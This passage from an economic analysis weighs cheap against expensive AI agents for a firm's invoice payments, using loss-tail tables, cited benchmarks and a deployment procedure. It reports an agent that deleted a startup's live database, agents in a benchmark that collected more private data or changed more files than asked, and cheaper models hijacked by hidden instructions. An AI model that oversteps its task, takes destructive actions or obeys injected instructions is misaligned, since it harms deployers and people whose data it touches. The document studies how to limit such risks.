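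*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a general market failure, in which competing firms deploy too many unmonitored agents because they don't pay the full cost of the harm. This conclusion comes from an economic model, and how far it applies depends on how much of the harm courts and contracts make the deployer pay for. That share can change after the deployer has bought the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a lawsuit against Google over false claims by its AI search feature, which allegedly cost Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

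### Whether a limit or a review would cost less

The expensive agent has to be a better buy than other ways of reducing the same losses. At an α of 1.5, a control that stopped half of the cheap agent's serious errors would be worth up to $60,000 a year to the firm, and one that stopped nine in ten up to $180,000. Checking 5% of tasks costs $50,000, so it would be worth the money if it stopped errors at either rate, but not if the clerks approve payments out of habit.

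A simple limit can make a cheap agent's mistakes much less expensive. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes agents that order stock and sometimes order far too much after running out. Capping each agent's orders at a fixed budget reduced total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The budget stopped the agents' most expensive mistakes but didn't make them better at planning. These figures compare each agent with and without a budget, so they don't show whether a limited cheap agent beats a stronger one.

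Limits are least useful where they would block the work itself. If the firm had to send large payments to new suppliers every day, a low cap on such payments would stop much of its business, and the expensive agent would be easier to justify.

### When the expensive agent has the heavier tail

The firm might let the expensive agent pay any amount to any supplier because it makes so few errors, but limit the cheap agent to small payments to known suppliers. The expensive agent's α might then be 1.5 and the cheap agent's 3.

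| | Cheap agent, narrow permissions | Expensive agent, wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors a year, on average | 10 | 1 |
| Average loss per serious error | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Average total cost of a year | $170,000 | $230,000 |
| Yearly loss at the 99.9% level | $365,000 | $1.03 million |
| Years between errors above $1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Here the expensive agent costs more on average and has worse bad years. Although it errs a tenth as often, it makes more of the errors that cost over about $46,000. Wide permissions might let it do extra work, but that work would have to be worth at least $60,000 a year, or about $138,000 with a 10% charge on capital. If the firm gave the expensive agent the same narrow permissions as the cheap one, its average cost would fall to $215,000, still $45,000 more than the cheap agent's.

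PocketOS was using a flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, when an agent deleted its database and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, emphasises that the agent had access to the live systems instead of a test copy. A cheaper agent with the same access might have done the same damage, so the incident supports limiting agents' permissions more than avoiding expensive models.

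Capable agents can also cause harm by doing more than they were asked. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday assistant tasks, includes 12 cases that check for harmful side effects. Kimi-K2.7-Code was the most capable model overall but scored 51.3 out of 100 on these cases, while GLM-5.1 scored 59.5. Unsafe behaviour often came from agents that collected more private information, or changed more files, than the request needed. Twelve cases are too few to rank models reliably.

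### Buying the strongest model or using it selectively

Some developers advise buying the strongest model as a rule. The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, tells users to choose the "latest-generation, best-tier model" for any bot that can run tools, because attackers can more easily hijack smaller and cheaper models with hidden instructions. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, gives a different reason in VentureBeat's *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow*. He uses the large Opus 4.5 for everything because it needs less steering, which he says makes it "almost always faster" in the end. Anthropic sells that model, and his argument is about saving the time of a person who corrects the agent as it works, which doesn't apply to a firm whose agent pays invoices unattended.

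The opposing advice is to pay for strong models only where they are worth the money. Abbas and colleagues call frontier capability "a resource to allocate, not a default state to maintain." For an agent that handles many customer requests, they would separate writing from acting, so that the agent can draft an explanation of a refund but not issue the refund without another check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents working across several organisations, also accepts that a higher failure rate may be tolerable where the possible harm is minor.

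The two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenClaw's warning concerns agents that can act or that read untrusted material, and OpenClaw suggests that anyone who must use a smaller model restrict what it can reach. Selective use depends on recognising a dangerous task before the agent acts. A deployer that can neither recognise its dangerous tasks nor limit the agent has the best reason to buy the strongest model for everything. Zellinger and Thomson gave similar advice, but they based it on tests in which the better model cost only cents more per query.

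### Long tasks with steps that nobody can undo

Sometimes no available model is good enough. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, studied how the best choice of model changes with the length of a task. If a model gets each step right with probability ρ, and one wrong step spoils the task, it completes a task of L steps with probability ρ^L. Suppose model a is less reliable than model b but also uses less energy, money or time per step (r_a against r_b). Model a then uses less per completed task only if

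L < ln(r_b / r_a) / ln(ρ_b / ρ_a).

In one example, a small model gets 95% of steps right and uses a tenth of the energy of a large model that gets 99% right. On 20-step tasks, the small model succeeds 36% of the time and the large one 82%, but the small one still uses only about a quarter as much energy per successful task. Beyond about 56 steps, the large model uses less energy per success.

Retries alone would not make the cheap agent a false economy for the firm. If an invoice took ten steps, and the cost per step stayed the same on longer tasks, the cheap agent would have the lower cost per success on tasks of up to about 436 steps.

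Siraj and Barbati tested 15 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on two artificial tasks: keeping the running total of an order and making a series of changes to a customer's account. They asked which models had a 90% chance of finishing at the first attempt, as a deployer might require when mistakes are irreversible. On the account task, no model met this requirement beyond about nine steps. On the order task, the largest model met it up to about 230 steps, though this is an extrapolation because the runs stopped at 150. When no model meets the requirement, they advise changing the task, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible step.

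The pilot's limit of nine steps doesn't apply to the best commercial agents, which are much stronger than the models it tested. The pilot also used only 15 runs per model and task, and it counted every wrong step as a failure, including harmless ones. But small error rates per step add up over long tasks for strong agents too. An agent that takes a wrong irreversible step once in 10,000 steps would do so in about 1% of 100-step tasks.

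### A procedure for a deployer

A deployer can begin with the cheapest estimates and stop once the remaining unknowns can't change its choice.

1. **Rule out unacceptable agents.** Set a maximum probability for each harm that has no price, such as a leak of medical records, and reject any agent that exceeds it, as Abbas and colleagues recommend. If only one agent is left, stop.
2. **Measure the saving.** Run both agents on the same sample of real tasks and compare their cost per success. For the firm, 1,000 completed tasks would cost about $200 with the cheap agent and $2,000 with the expensive one. If the saving is negligible, buy the agent that errs less and stop.
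3. **Find the largest possible loss.** Work out what each agent could do with the permissions it will actually have, including what one defect could do across many tasks, and how much of the loss the deployer would bear. Set the limits that cost little, and test them. Then multiply the largest loss per error by the highest number of extra errors that seems possible. If the result is below the saving, buy the cheap agent and stop. With a limit of $15,000 per error and at most ten extra errors a year, the firm could lose $150,000 more, so it would stop here.
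4. **Count serious errors.** Start with the cheap agent. At the assumed rate, 30,000 runs would cost the firm $5,400 and produce about three serious errors, which would put the yearly number between about two and 29. Include unusual cases on purpose, but count them separately. Divide the saving by the number of extra errors to get the break-even price.
5. **Ask which average losses would change the choice.** Compare the break-even price with the deployer's own invoice amounts, its clerks' past mistakes and any insurance quotes. Add a charge for capital if a bad year would be hard to survive. Stop if every plausible tail leads to the same choice, or if a wrong choice would cost less than the next test.
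6. **Price the alternatives.** If the choice is still open, add up the cost of the cheap agent with checks on risky tasks, and of the cheap agent with those tasks sent to the expensive one. Measure how many planted errors the reviewers catch instead of assuming a rate. Choose the arrangement with the lowest total cost, including losses. If two are close, take the one with the smaller worst loss.
7. **Test the chosen arrangement on new cases.** Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use half of their cases to find the cheapest review rule that meets a reliability target, then test that rule unchanged on the other half. If it fails, they don't adjust it and test it again on the same cases. When only a price or a target changes, they recalculate from existing records, but when the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes, they run the tests again. A deployer should do the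 same, starting from step 3 if the agent's permissions have changed.
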